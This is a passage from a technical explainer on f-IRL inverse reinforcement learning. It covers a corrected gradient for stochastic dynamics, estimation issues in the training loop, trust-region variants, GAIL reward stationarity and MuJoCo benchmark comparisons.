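with the covariance taken over trajectories of the soft-optimal policy under the real dynamics. The only change to the formula is that ∇Q − ∇V replaces ∇r.

Gleave and Toyer show that ∇V(s) is the expected sum of ∇r from s onwards under the policy. ∇Q(s, a) is the same expected sum once the agent has chosen a, so ∇Q − ∇V is the part due to the choice of action. In the gamble, when the gradient is taken with respect to the good state's reward, ∇Q − ∇V after the risky action is ½ − ¼ = ¼, whichever way the coin lands. The original formula instead uses ∇r, which is 1 if the coin lands well and 0 if it lands badly.

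With deterministic transitions, ∇Q(s_t, a_t) equals ∇r(s_{t+1}) + ∇V(s_{t+1}). Each ∇V in the sum then cancels with the next, except the one at the start, and what is left is

Σₜ ∇r_θ(s_t) − ∇V(s_0).

If every run starts in the same state, ∇V(s_0) is constant, so its covariance with anything is zero. This recovers the original theorem and shows where it uses both conditions.

### Published versions

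Yang, Gao and Yuan (2024), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, prove the general result. They study problems, such as reward shaping and learning from human preferences, in which an outer objective depends on the soft-optimal policy for an adjustable reward. For any loss that is an average over trajectories, they derive a gradient that contains the sum of ∇Q − ∇V and holds under random transitions. Replacing their loss with the total of h_f, while holding the density ratios fixed, gives the corrected f-IRL gradient, except that they discount later rewards.

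Their proof covers finite sets of states and actions. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) extends it to continuous ones, and to policy networks that cannot represent the soft-optimal policy exactly. Its method estimates ∇Q and ∇V much as Q-learning would, with ∇r in place of the reward. The remaining error depends on how closely the network can approximate the soft-optimal policy. Neither paper is about f-IRL, and there seems to be no published correction of the f-IRL theorem.

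Because ∇r has one component for each reward parameter, this approach needs a very large value estimate when the reward is a neural network. For f-IRL, one can rearrange the corrected gradient to avoid that:

∇L_f(θ) = (1 / αT) · E[ Σₖ ∇r_θ(s_k) · Σ_{t<k} A_h(s_t, a_t) ].

A_h(s, a) is the expected remaining total of h_f after choosing a in s, minus the expected remaining total before choosing. The rearrangement works because an action cannot affect the h_f already collected and A_h averages to zero over the actions in each state. It needs only a scalar value function for h_f. A descent step raises the reward of a state when the decisions leading to it lowered the expected total of h_f. This version is also original, and nobody appears to have tested it.

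### What the implementation computes

Ni and colleagues do not sample from the exponential formula. Their algorithm trains a policy on the current reward with soft actor-critic, a standard method for approximating soft-optimal policies, and then runs that policy in the environment. The trajectories therefore contain real luck, in the right proportions. The algorithm then computes the covariance with Σ∇r from the original theorem. (On the benchmark tasks it also mixes in expert trajectories, which is a separate approximation.)

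Along any trajectory, Σ∇r splits into the total expected from the starting state, the changes due to the agent's actions, and the changes due to random transitions. The corrected gradient uses only the changes due to actions. With a fully trained policy, the implementation computes the corrected gradient plus two covariances, one with the total expected from the starting state and one with the changes due to random transitions. When transitions are random, the result is generally not the gradient for either the real policy or the formula's imaginary agent.

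The extra terms are zero when the state distributions match perfectly, because every density ratio is then 1 and the total of h_f is the same on every run. They are also zero in the gamble if the expert's outcomes occur with the true odds, because both outcomes of the risky action then have the same density ratio.

This fails when the expert has been lucky. Suppose that in ten demonstrations the expert plays safe five times and gambles five times, winning four. The expert's shares are then 0.5 for the safe state, 0.4 for the good one and 0.1 for the bad one. A learner that gambles half the time has shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. No other policy gets closer in forward KL, because the learner cannot change the odds of the gamble.

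| Gradient with respect to | r(safe) | r(good) | r(bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected formula | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Formula as implemented | 0 | −0.15 | 0.15 |

The implemented update raises the good state's reward and lowers the bad state's by the same amount. This leaves the average value of gambling unchanged, so the policy doesn't change either. The next update is therefore identical, and the two rewards keep moving apart for as long as training lasts. Ni and colleagues limit their reward network's output to between −10 and 10, which would stop this drift but not remove its cause.

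When the odds are uneven, the policy also gets worse. Suppose the gamble succeeds 80% of the time, but an expert who gambles in half of the demonstrations happens to win only half of those gambles. The learner's best policy is still to gamble half the time, but with one reward per state and small steps, the implemented update settles at a gambling probability of about 0.45.

A random start can distort the reward even when the learner could match the expert exactly. In the example with rooms X and Y, suppose the expert goes from X to A nine times in ten, while the learner picks A and B equally often. No reward can change how often the robot reaches C, so the correct gradient for r(C) is zero. Under reverse KL, the implemented gradient is −0.128, so the update raises r(C). The gap between r(A) and r(B) still changes by the right amount, and the learner's behaviour does not get worse. The error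 in r(C) would matter only if someone reused the reward in an environment where the robot can choose to go to C.

### How much it matters

Random transitions probably have little effect in the experiments that Ni and colleagues report. Their point-mass task has linear dynamics and always starts in the same corner. The walking and reaching tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that computes a definite next state from the current state and action. The standard versions of these tasks add a little noise to the starting position and velocity, so they slightly violate the condition of a fixed start.

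For the exponential formula itself, the size of the error depends on how widely the outcomes differ relative to the temperature. These are its probabilities for the gamble at α = 1, where both true probabilities are always 0.5:

| Worth of the two outcomes | Risky action | Good outcome after it |
|---|---|---|
| +2 or −2 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| +1 or −1 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| +0.2 or −0.2 | 0.505 | 0.60 |

Small amounts of randomness hardly affect the choice of action, but they still shift the outcome noticeably. A low temperature magnifies both errors. Ni and colleagues use α = 0.2 on the walking tasks, and at that temperature a gamble between +0.2 and −0.2 would give the probabilities in the middle row.

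Discounting may matter more than randomness in these simulators. The theorem gives all T steps equal weight, but soft actor-critic normally discounts later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1. Each Q then contains γV instead of V, so the soft values no longer cancel completely, even with deterministic transitions.

The fault would be more serious for a robot on a slippery floor or a car among other drivers, where the same action can lead to very different states. Missing information has a similar effect, because a deterministic world can look random to an agent that sees only part of it. The number of demonstrations also matters. Ni and colleagues train on as few as one expert trajectory, which is reasonable in a deterministic simulator. In a random environment, a single trajectory would reflect the expert's luck as well as its choices, and the implemented gradient would adjust the reward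 to account for both.

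## The training loop and its estimates

When there are only a few states, a computer can follow an exact gradient. Gleave and Toyer describe a training loop that does this for MaxEnt IRL. Soft value iteration finds the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, rolling that policy forward gives the exact frequency with which it visits each state, and a gradient step then updates the reward. A walking robot has too many states for this, so Ni and colleagues estimate each quantity instead, in a loop they present as Algorithm 1.

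### One turn of the loop

The algorithm takes either a formula for the expert's state density or a set of states the expert visited. It returns a reward and a policy trained on that reward.

```
Input:   expert density ρ_E(s), or a set of expert states
         divergence f, temperature α, step size λ
Output:  reward r_θ and policy π

start with a random reward network r_θ and a random policy π
repeat
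    train π on the reward r_θ with soft actor-critic
    run π to collect trajectories 1, ..., N
    if the expert density is known:
        fit a density model q to the learner's states
        u(s) = ρ_E(s) / q(s)
    otherwise:
        train a classifier D to tell expert states from learner states
        u(s) = D(s) / (1 − D(s))
    for each trajectory i:
        H_i = sum of h_f(u(s_t)) over its steps
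        R_i = sum of r_θ(s_t) over its steps
    g = (1/αT) · gradient in θ of the average of (H_i − mean H) · R_i
    θ = θ − λ g
```

The line for g is the theorem's covariance in a form that is easy to program. With the H values held fixed, the gradient of the average equals the covariance of H with Σ∇r, so one backward pass through the reward network is enough to compute it.

Each trajectory, whatever its length, contributes one pair of numbers to the covariance. Ten trajectories of 1,000 steps contain 10,000 states but provide only ten data points. g is then a weighted sum of ten trajectory gradients, which is a noisy estimate when the reward network has thousands of weights.

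### Fitting a density to the learner's states

Ni and colleagues released separate programs for the two kinds of input. The density version runs on tasks such as Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, where the target density is given by a formula (a Gaussian, for instance). The learner's density has no formula, so the algorithm estimates it from samples.

Ni and colleagues use a kernel density estimate, which places a small dome of probability on each sampled state and averages the domes. Each dome is an Epanechnikov kernel, an upside-down parabola that falls to zero at a distance of 0.02 from the state. In each epoch, or pass through the loop, they collect 1,000 trajectories of 30 steps, which gives 30,000 states for the estimate.

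The estimate is zero anywhere further than 0.02 from every sample, which would make the density ratio infinite. This isn't a problem here, because the covariance uses u only at states the learner has just visited, and each of those has at least its own dome. But that dome also sets a minimum for the estimate at every sampled point. For a position with two coordinates, one dome is 2/(π · 0.02²) high, and dividing by 30,000 gives a minimum density of about 0.053. If the true density at a rarely visited point is 0.005, the estimate is at least ten times too high and the ratio at least ten times too low.

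Kernel estimates also need the state to have few dimensions. A box 0.04 wide covers 1/625 of a unit square. In eleven dimensions, the size of the state in the standard Hopper task (a one-legged hopping robot), a box of the same width covers about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of a unit cube. Almost no sample would then have neighbours, and the estimate would show little more than where the samples are.

### Getting the ratio from a classifier

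For the walking tasks, the algorithm skips the two densities and estimates their ratio directly. A classifier D(s) outputs the probability that a state came from the expert, and training maximises

E_expert[ log D(s) ] + E_learner[ log(1 − D(s)) ].

At any one state, this contributes ρ_E log D + ρ_θ log(1 − D). Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives ρ_E/D = ρ_θ/(1 − D), so

D(s) = ρ_E(s) / ( ρ_E(s) + ρ_θ(s) ) and D(s) / (1 − D(s)) = ρ_E(s) / ρ_θ(s) = u(s).

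The derivation assumes that the two averages have equal weight. If the classifier is trained on c expert states for every learner state and weights every state equally, it estimates c·u instead of u. This multiplies the gradient by c for forward KL and has no effect for reverse KL. For Jensen-Shannon, it changes the relative values of h_f, and therefore the direction of the gradient.

The derivation also assumes unlimited data and a perfectly trained classifier. Errors matter most where D is close to 0 or 1, because small differences there correspond to large differences in the ratio:

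| Classifier output D | Ratio u | h_f, forward KL | h_f, reverse KL | h_f, Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 6.91 | −0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | −0.010 | 4.60 | −0.010 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −99 | −4.60 | −4.61 |
| 0.999 | 999 | −999 | −6.91 | −6.91 |

If the classifier outputs 0.999 when it should output 0.99, forward KL's h_f is ten times too large, and that one state can dominate its trajectory's total. The same error changes h_f by 2.3 for reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon. In states that the learner visits but the expert rarely does, only reverse KL is sensitive to classifier errors.

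Implementations often limit the classifier's logit, log(D/(1 − D)), which is also the estimate of log u. Ni and colleagues state a limit of ±10 for the discriminators of the rival methods they test. In f-IRL, the same limit would keep u between 0.000045 and about 22,000. Reverse KL's h_f would then stay between −10 and 10, while forward KL's could still reach about −22,000. If two states reach the same end of the limit, they also get the same h_f, even if one is much closer to where the expert goes.

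### The policy is never fully trained

The theorem requires a soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Training one from scratch after every reward step would take far too long, so Ni and colleagues start each round of training from the previous policy (a warm start). On Reacher, a round is only 10 episodes. They also keep the replay buffer, soft actor-critic's store of past transitions. Changing the reward doesn't affect which state followed which, so old transitions can be reused once their rewards are recomputed.

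This is reasonable if the reward changes slowly. For α = 1, Chen and colleagues prove that if no reward changes by more than ε, the soft-optimal policy's action probabilities in any state change by at most |A|ε / (2(1 − γ)) in total variation, where |A| is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. With two actions and γ = 0.9, changing every reward by up to 0.01 changes either action's probability by at most 0.1.

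Suppose a robot has two buttons and the expert presses the left one 80% of the time. With α = 1, the learner matches this when the left reward exceeds the right one by log 4, or about 1.39. If both rewards start at zero and the policy is fully trained, forward KL steps of size 1 raise the difference steadily towards 1.39. Larger steps can make it overshoot.

Now suppose each round of training closes only a tenth of the gap between the policy's log-odds and the reward difference. The learner still presses "left" too rarely, so the updates keep raising the left reward, and the reward difference reaches 3.05 before it starts to fall. The learner's share of left presses peaks later, at 0.89, and then falls too. Reward updates one twentieth as large avoid the overshoot but take much longer to converge. If training stopped when the reward difference was near its peak, the saved reward would be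 more than twice as strong as it should be, and a new policy fully trained on it would press "left" about 95% of the time.

### When the learner never reaches the expert's states

A worse problem arises early in training, when the learner may not visit any of the states the expert visits. Suppose the learner presses one of 1,000 buttons, each leading to its own room, and the expert always goes to room 7. The learner starts with every reward at zero and chooses at random. The probability that it never reaches room 7 in ten runs is 0.99.

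In the other rooms, the expert's share is zero, so u = 0. Forward KL's h_f is therefore 0 on all ten runs, the covariance is zero, and the reward doesn't change. Jensen-Shannon gives the same result. Reverse KL gives infinite values. Limiting the logit makes all ten values finite and equal, so the covariance is again zero.

For forward KL, the exact gradient with respect to r(7) is −0.999, which is large and in the right direction. The estimate from ten runs is correct on average, but it is zero about 99 times in 100 and near −100 in almost all the remaining cases.

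On the walking tasks, Ni and colleagues deal with this by taking the covariance over a mixture of ten learner and ten expert trajectories for every reward step. In the example, half the runs in the mixture now end in room 7, where u = 1,000, and the others have u = 0. The covariance with visits to room 7 gives a gradient of about −250, so the reward there rises at once.

The sign is right, but the size is 250 times too large. With a classifier, even that factor would be arbitrary. When all ten learner runs miss room 7, the classifier gets no learner samples from it, so more training pushes D towards 1 there until it reaches the limit. At a logit of 10, the forward KL gradient would be about −5,500.

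The mixture needs whole expert state trajectories, which a density formula doesn't supply. With only one demonstration, the expert half of the mixture can contain only that trajectory.

### The bias from the mixture

The theorem's covariance is over the learner's trajectories, so estimating it from the mixture gives a biased gradient until the learner matches the expert. At an exact match, the update is zero whichever trajectories are in the sample.

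Before then, the direction can be wrong as well as the size. In the earlier example with three buttons, the expert reaches left, middle and right with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the learner reaches each a third of the time. Using the exact density ratios, the gradients are:

| Gradient with respect to | r(left) | r(middle) | r(right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, learner only | −0.267 | 0.033 | 0.233 |
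| Forward KL, mixture | −0.285 | 0.092 | 0.193 |
| Reverse KL, learner only | −0.276 | −0.045 | 0.321 |
| Reverse KL, mixture | −0.284 | 0.027 | 0.257 |
| Jensen-Shannon (doubled), learner only | −0.128 | 0.001 | 0.127 |
| Jensen-Shannon (doubled), mixture | −0.135 | 0.031 | 0.104 |

For reverse KL, the mixture lowers the middle state's reward instead of raising it. If the steps are small, each of the three mixture gradients still lowers its divergence here, but the learner no longer follows the path that the divergence's own gradient would give.

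If the reward is too simple to reproduce the expert, the point where training stops can also shift. In the earlier example with two presses and a reward of θ on state a alone, forward KL is lowest at θ = 0.602, but the mixture update stops at 0.597. The shift is small because the learner's trajectories are already close to the expert's.

There is a standard way to remove this bias. Ni and colleagues took the mixture from guided cost learning, a method for MaxEnt IRL, which also gives each trajectory an importance weight. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) describes the weights, whose denominator is the trajectory's probability under the mixture. For f-IRL, the right weight would be

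w(τ) = ρ_θ(τ) / ( ½ρ_θ(τ) + ½ρ_E(τ) ).

In the example with 1,000 rooms, the expert's runs get a weight of about 0.002 and the learner's other runs get a weight of 2. With ten runs of each kind, the weighted covariance gives a gradient of −0.998, almost exactly the true value. The weights would solve the exploration problem without the bias, but computing them requires the probability of each complete trajectory under the expert's policy, which is unknown and hard to estimate from a few demonstrations.

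An experiment in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) suggests that approximate weights can be good enough. It used 40 demonstrations from four known distributions over the paths of a point mass. The learned distribution's KL divergence from the true one, summed over 100 time steps, was 231 with the true demonstration weights and 273 with estimated weights. Without weights, the method recovered a similar average path but greatly overestimated the spread. The system was simple and the objective was different, so these numbers don't carry over to f-IRL, but an unweighted mixture might distort the spread of the learner's states there too.

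### What the estimates cost

On Reacher, Ni and colleagues run the loop for 800 epochs. At 30 steps per trajectory, training the policy takes 240,000 environment steps, and collecting trajectories for the density model of visited states takes 24 million, about 99% of the total. This is practical in a simulator but would be very slow on a real arm.

The classifier version needs far fewer trajectories. Ten learner runs of 1,000 steps add up to 10,000 steps per reward update, plus the steps used to train the policy. Chen and colleagues timed one iteration of f-IRL at 16 to 85 seconds, depending on the task.

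A method can also learn the reward without the loop. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) uses a reward built offline from expert states alone. A network is trained to reconstruct those states, and the reward is high wherever the reconstruction is good. Some states the expert never visited also get a high reward, and a policy trained later can exploit them, for example by standing still in an unusual pose. The method searches for such states afterwards and subtracts reward around them. In f-IRL, the learner's runs expose many of these errors during training, because a state that the learner visits but the expert does not gets a low density ratio.

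### Limiting the size of reward steps

Several recent methods try to keep the reward from changing faster than the policy can adapt. Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), a likelihood method by Chen and colleagues, borrows the idea of a trust region, which is a neighbourhood of the current solution where a simple approximation is still reliable.

The likelihood, ℓ(θ), equals the expert's expected reward minus the learner's soft value at the start, up to a constant. Computing ℓ for a new reward would require a new soft-optimal policy. PIRO instead uses an approximation, ℓ_old(θ), which keeps the old policy and changes only the reward. Chen and colleagues prove that

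ℓ(θ) ≥ ℓ_old(θ) − Cε,

where ε is the largest change in the reward of any state and action. The two sides are equal at the old reward, so any new reward that raises the right-hand side must also raise the likelihood.

The constant C is so large that the exact rule never changes the reward. For CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, Chen and colleagues calculate C as about 111,374, with two actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9. But changing each reward by at most ε can raise ℓ_old by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε. The penalty is thousands of times larger than any possible gain, so the right-hand side is always highest at the old reward. This holds for any number of actions and any discount factor, because C is at least 2|A|/(1 − γ)². Chen and colleagues mention that the bound might peak at the old reward, but treat this as a limitation outside the scope of their paper. Their guarantee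 that the likelihood never falls is correct, but it doesn't imply that the likelihood rises.

The practical version replaces C with an adjustable coefficient μ, and ε with a distance d, the square root of the summed squared reward changes over a sample of states and actions. The update is

θ_new = the θ that maximises ℓ_old(θ) − μ·d(θ).

After each update, PIRO compares d with a target. It multiplies μ by y if d is more than x times the target, and divides μ by y if d is less than the target divided by x. In the experiments, the target is 0.5 and x and y are both 1.5. On CartPole, this version reached a final reward of 314, compared with 19 for the theoretical C.

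It's unclear how much of PIRO's performance comes from the penalty. The published settings list one gradient step on the reward per iteration, starting from the old reward, where d is zero and has a kink, so its slope is undefined. If the software sets the slope there to zero, as is common, the penalty has no effect and the step is an ordinary likelihood gradient step. With more steps per iteration, the penalty would take effect from the second. PIRO also took longer than f-IRL, at 96 to 178 seconds per iteration. Chen and colleagues report much more stable training with PIRO, but f-IRL scored far lower in their runs than in its original paper, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

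Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the reward to fit the unfinished policy. Their method, TRIRL, first proposes a large reward step and then trains the policy under a limit on how far it may move from the old one. The limit has a multiplier η ≥ 0, which is larger when the limit is tighter. They prove that the resulting policy is exactly soft-optimal for the reward reached by a smaller step in the same direction, equal to the original step divided by 1 + η. TRIRL then shortens the reward step to that length, so the policy is again soft-optimal for the reward.

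In the two-button example, a policy that closes a tenth of the gap corresponds to η = 9. TRIRL would keep only a tenth of each proposed reward change, and the lag that pushed the reward difference to 3.05 could not build up.

The proof assumes exact density ratios and an exact solution of the limited policy problem. Diwan and colleagues estimate the ratios with a classifier and acknowledge that errors in the classifier and the neural networks weaken the guarantee. Their method minimises reverse KL between state-action distributions, and they leave other f-divergences to future work. It also updates the reward directly from the log ratio instead of using f-IRL's covariance, so their result can't simply be added to Algorithm 1.

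## Training a new policy from the learned reward

The training loop returns a reward and a policy. The policy may imitate the expert well even if the final reward is useless on its own, because the policy was also trained on every earlier version of the reward. Ni and colleagues claim that f-IRL's final reward is stationary, so a new policy trained on it from scratch will also match the expert. They contrast it with the scores used in adversarial imitation, which change with the policy and have no use after training.

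### Why GAIL leaves no reward behind

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, alternates between training two networks, a discriminator and a policy. The discriminator learns to output the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the policy. The policy takes a training step towards producing pairs that the discriminator scores highly. The discriminator is then updated to distinguish the new policy's pairs from the expert's.

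With enough data and training, D follows the same formula as f-IRL's classifier, but applied to pairs instead of states. A high output means the current learner chooses a pair less often than the expert does. Once the learner matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, and any reward computed from it is constant.

The example with three buttons shows what happens to a new policy. The expert presses left, middle and right with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose we freeze the discriminator at some stage, use log(D / (1 − D)) as the reward, and train a new soft-optimal policy on it with α = 1:

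| Learner when we freeze D | Discriminator's outputs | Rewards | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.64, 0.47, 0.23 | 0.59, −0.11, −1.20 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.33 | 0.18, 0, −0.69 | 0.44, 0.37, 0.19 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

As the learner improves, its discriminator becomes a worse reward for training a new policy. The discriminator in the first row works only because the learner starts out choosing uniformly, which makes the density ratio proportional to the expert's probabilities. In the last row, the learner matches the expert exactly, and the new policy learns nothing. GAIL still ends with a good policy because its policy network keeps what it learned from earlier discriminators.

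An entropy bonus complicates this argument, though Ni and colleagues do not discuss it. The bonus pulls the learner towards uniform choices, so the learner settles slightly short of the expert. With α = 0.2, the learner in the example settles at 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13, and the discriminator's outputs are 0.52, 0.49 and 0.44. A new policy trained on those outputs at the same temperature would reproduce the learner exactly.

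The final discriminator can therefore be a usable reward in principle, but in practice it would have to be very accurate. An error of 0.025 in an output near one half shifts the reward by about 0.1, which at a temperature of α = 0.2 changes the odds between two buttons by a factor of about 1.65. f-IRL needs reward differences of a similar size at this temperature, but it builds them up over many updates, while a discriminator's output depends on its latest fit.

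### Making the policy depend on the reward

f-IRL reverses the dependence. Its problem has two levels: the inner level trains a policy on the current reward, and the outer level changes the reward to reduce the divergence. In GAIL, the inner level fits the discriminator to the current policy, and the outer level changes the policy. Ni and colleagues call the two classes reward-dependent and policy-dependent.

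The soft-optimal policy for a given reward and temperature is unique, so every training run that finds it learns the same behaviour, wherever it starts. If f-IRL solves its problem exactly, its reward is therefore stationary by definition. This property does not depend on f-divergences or the covariance formula. MaxEnt IRL has it too, because it also defines the policy as the optimum of the reward.

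Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) tries to get a reward out of a discriminator by restricting its form to

D(s, a) = exp( f(s, a) ) / ( exp( f(s, a) ) + π(a | s) ).

The formula for D includes the policy's probability π(a | s), so when D is one half, f equals log π(a | s) and need not be constant. With this f as the reward, the expert's policy is soft-optimal at α = 1. Ni and colleagues object that this holds only at the end of training. Before that, a fully trained discriminator makes exp(f) equal to π(a | s) times the density ratio, so f still depends on the current policy.

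### The 2020 imitation benchmark

Ni and colleagues tested imitation on four simulated robots in MuJoCo: Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs), HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner) and Ant (four legs). They trained the experts with soft actor-critic on the true rewards, for 1 million steps on Hopper and 3 million on the others. They gave each imitation method 1, 4 or 16 expert trajectories and ran it with three random seeds.

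Ni and colleagues compared f-IRL with behaviour cloning, MaxEnt IRL, AIRL and f-MAX, which is Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu's extension of GAIL to other f-divergences. They used the reverse KL version of f-MAX and gave the baselines' rewards and discriminators only states as input. The table gives the learner's return (its total true reward in a run) as a share of the expert's, for 1, 4 and 16 trajectories in that order. Negative shares count as zero, and the f-IRL column averages the results for the three divergences, which differ mainly on Ant.

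| Task | f-IRL | MaxEnt IRL | f-MAX | AIRL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93, 0.92, 0.93 | 0.93, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.94, 0.93, 0.91 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0, 0.13, 0.16 |
| Walker2d | 0.89, 0.91, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.91 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.47 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.05, 0.08 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.94, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.91 | 0.71, 0.41, 0.65 | 0.19, 0.19, 0.19 | 0, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Ant | 0.74, 0.82, 0.79 | 0.54, 0.71, 0.81 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.62 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.22, 0.47 |

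f-IRL is far ahead of behaviour cloning and AIRL, and ahead of f-MAX everywhere except Hopper. Its lead over MaxEnt IRL is confined to Ant, and it disappears there with 16 trajectories. Even with one trajectory the gap is uncertain. MaxEnt IRL's average return on Ant was 3,179 with a standard deviation of 2,721, so one failed run out of three could account for most of the difference.

MaxEnt IRL is also simpler because its reward gradient does not involve a density ratio, so it needs no classifier to estimate one. On three of the four tasks, f-IRL's added complexity did not measurably improve the final return.

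The adversarial results depend heavily on tuning. Ni and colleagues report that f-MAX worked on three of the tasks only when they normalised the states, and on HalfCheetah only when they did not. They replaced AIRL's original policy optimiser with soft actor-critic, and could not get this version to work outside HalfCheetah despite extensive tuning. They used nearly the same settings for f-IRL on all four tasks, which is a practical advantage.

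AIRL's near-zero scores should not count against the method in general. *GRACE* (2025), which uses language models to produce reward functions, tested AIRL as a baseline with 200 expert trajectories, far more data than Ni and colleagues gave it. AIRL reached average returns of 2,028 on Hopper and 6,512 on Humanoid, a simulated human body, close to the 2,212 and 6,455 reached by a standard reinforcement learner trained on the true rewards. It was further behind on Walker (2,108 against 2,675) and Ant (4,308 against 6,239).

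### Retraining from scratch

These scores can't show whether the reward is stationary, because they all come from policies trained alongside the rewards. The direct test is to freeze the reward, discard the policy and train a new one to convergence. If the new policy fails but the same learning algorithm succeeds on the true reward, the learned reward is not stationary.

Ni and colleagues ran this test on rewards learned from one expert trajectory. They trained each new policy with soft actor-critic, the algorithm that had produced the experts, so they already knew it could solve the tasks. They then scored the new policies by the true reward, as a share of the expert's return:

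| Source of the reward | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL (average of three divergences) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| MaxEnt IRL | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | not tested | not tested | −0.03 | not tested |

New policies trained from the f-IRL rewards do about as well as the policies trained alongside those rewards, and somewhat better on HalfCheetah and Ant. The two-button example in the last section showed that an undertrained policy can leave the reward much too strong. Any errors of this kind here did not prevent the new policies from achieving similar returns.

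MaxEnt IRL also passes the test, averaging 0.90 over the four tasks compared with 0.91 for f-IRL. The test therefore supports all methods that define the policy by the reward, and gives little reason to prefer f-IRL among them.

MaxEnt IRL's result on Ant is odd because new policies trained from its rewards reached 0.79 of the expert's return, while the policies trained alongside those rewards averaged 0.54. Perhaps the rewards were good and the original policies got stuck, or the retraining used rewards from the more successful runs. Ni and colleagues don't report the number of retraining runs or the spread between them, so the small differences in the table mean little. The average over three divergences could also hide one that did worse than the others.

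Return is also a loose measure of how closely the new policy matches the expert, because a robot can earn as much as the expert by running in a different way. HalfCheetah scored 1.02, while a policy that reproduced the expert would score 1.00 apart from noise. Comparing the new policy's state marginal with the expert's would test the claim more directly, but Ni and colleagues did not report that comparison for these four robots.

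The retraining table includes no GAIL or f-MAX rewards, so it does not test the other half of the argument, that an adversarial discriminator fails as a reward. AIRL's failure on HalfCheetah does not test this either, because its original policy had reached only 0.19 of the expert's return. Ni and colleagues also reused rewards on an ant with two disabled legs, but that test changes the dynamics as well.

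### Two newer benchmarks that disagree

Two 2025 papers reran f-IRL as a baseline, with one expert trajectory for each walking or running task. Both measured imitation, but neither trained a new policy from f-IRL's learned reward.

In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared f-IRL with their own version of maximum likelihood IRL, a close relative of MaxEnt IRL. They took the expert data from the f-IRL code release, used three seeds and averaged 20 trajectories per seed. Chen and colleagues compared f-IRL with PIRO and eleven other methods, averaging five runs. They also used the f-IRL demonstrations for the MuJoCo tasks, and kept each method's original settings except that they standardised batch sizes and numbers of training steps.

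| Task | f-IRL in the original tests | f-IRL in Zhang's comparison | f-IRL in Chen's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Walker2d | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Ant | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Humanoid | not tested | not tested | 0.09 |

Zhang and colleagues roughly reproduced the original results. Their HalfCheetah expert has a return of 5,098, less than half that of the 2020 expert, so on that task only the shares of expert return are comparable. Their own method reached 0.91 of the expert's return on Hopper, 0.97 on Walker2d, 1.00 on HalfCheetah and 0.83 on Ant. It beat f-IRL on every task, but on Ant by only 66 points of return, well within the variation between f-IRL's runs. They also note that f-IRL has no convergence guarantee, whereas they prove one for their method with very wide neural networks.

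f-IRL scored so low in Chen and colleagues' comparison that it seems to have learned almost nothing. Its return on Ant was 980. The standard Ant task gives a reward of about 1 per step for staying upright, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps gets about 1,000. GAIL, AIRL and two other methods also had returns between 920 and 1,000. On HalfCheetah, f-IRL's return was −0.7, which is what a robot that barely moves would get.

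The demonstrations and the simulator are unlikely to have caused f-IRL's poor results. In the same comparison, an earlier version of maximum likelihood IRL reached between 0.87 and 1.01 of the expert's return on the five tasks, and PIRO reached between 0.93 and 1.08. The standardised settings may have suited f-IRL badly, or the baseline's code may have had a fault. Two other groups got f-IRL to work on the same kinds of task, so these results are better evidence that f-IRL is sensitive to the set-up than that the method itself is limited.

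Chen and colleagues also tested f-IRL on tasks for which it had no earlier results. In three mazes that an ant robot must cross, it scored 3.6, 1.1 and 0.9, against 35.6, 26.9 and 11.5 for the expert and 25.7, 9.4 and 8.8 for PIRO. On a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen, with ten expert trajectories instead of one, it scored −65, against 1,063 for the expert and 254 for PIRO. f-IRL may be weak on these tasks, but these results cannot establish that, because it also fails on Hopper in the same set-up. Chen and colleagues did train new policies from a learned reward, but only for PIRO and without a baseline.

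### Recent work without a direct comparison

In 2026, Malomgré and Simoens used f-IRL with reverse KL as a baseline, adding its reward, multiplied by a weight λ, to the environment's true reward. They tried λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 with five seeds each. The best weight was 1 on Swimmer, 0.1 on Hopper and Walker2d, and 0.01 on HalfCheetah and Ant.

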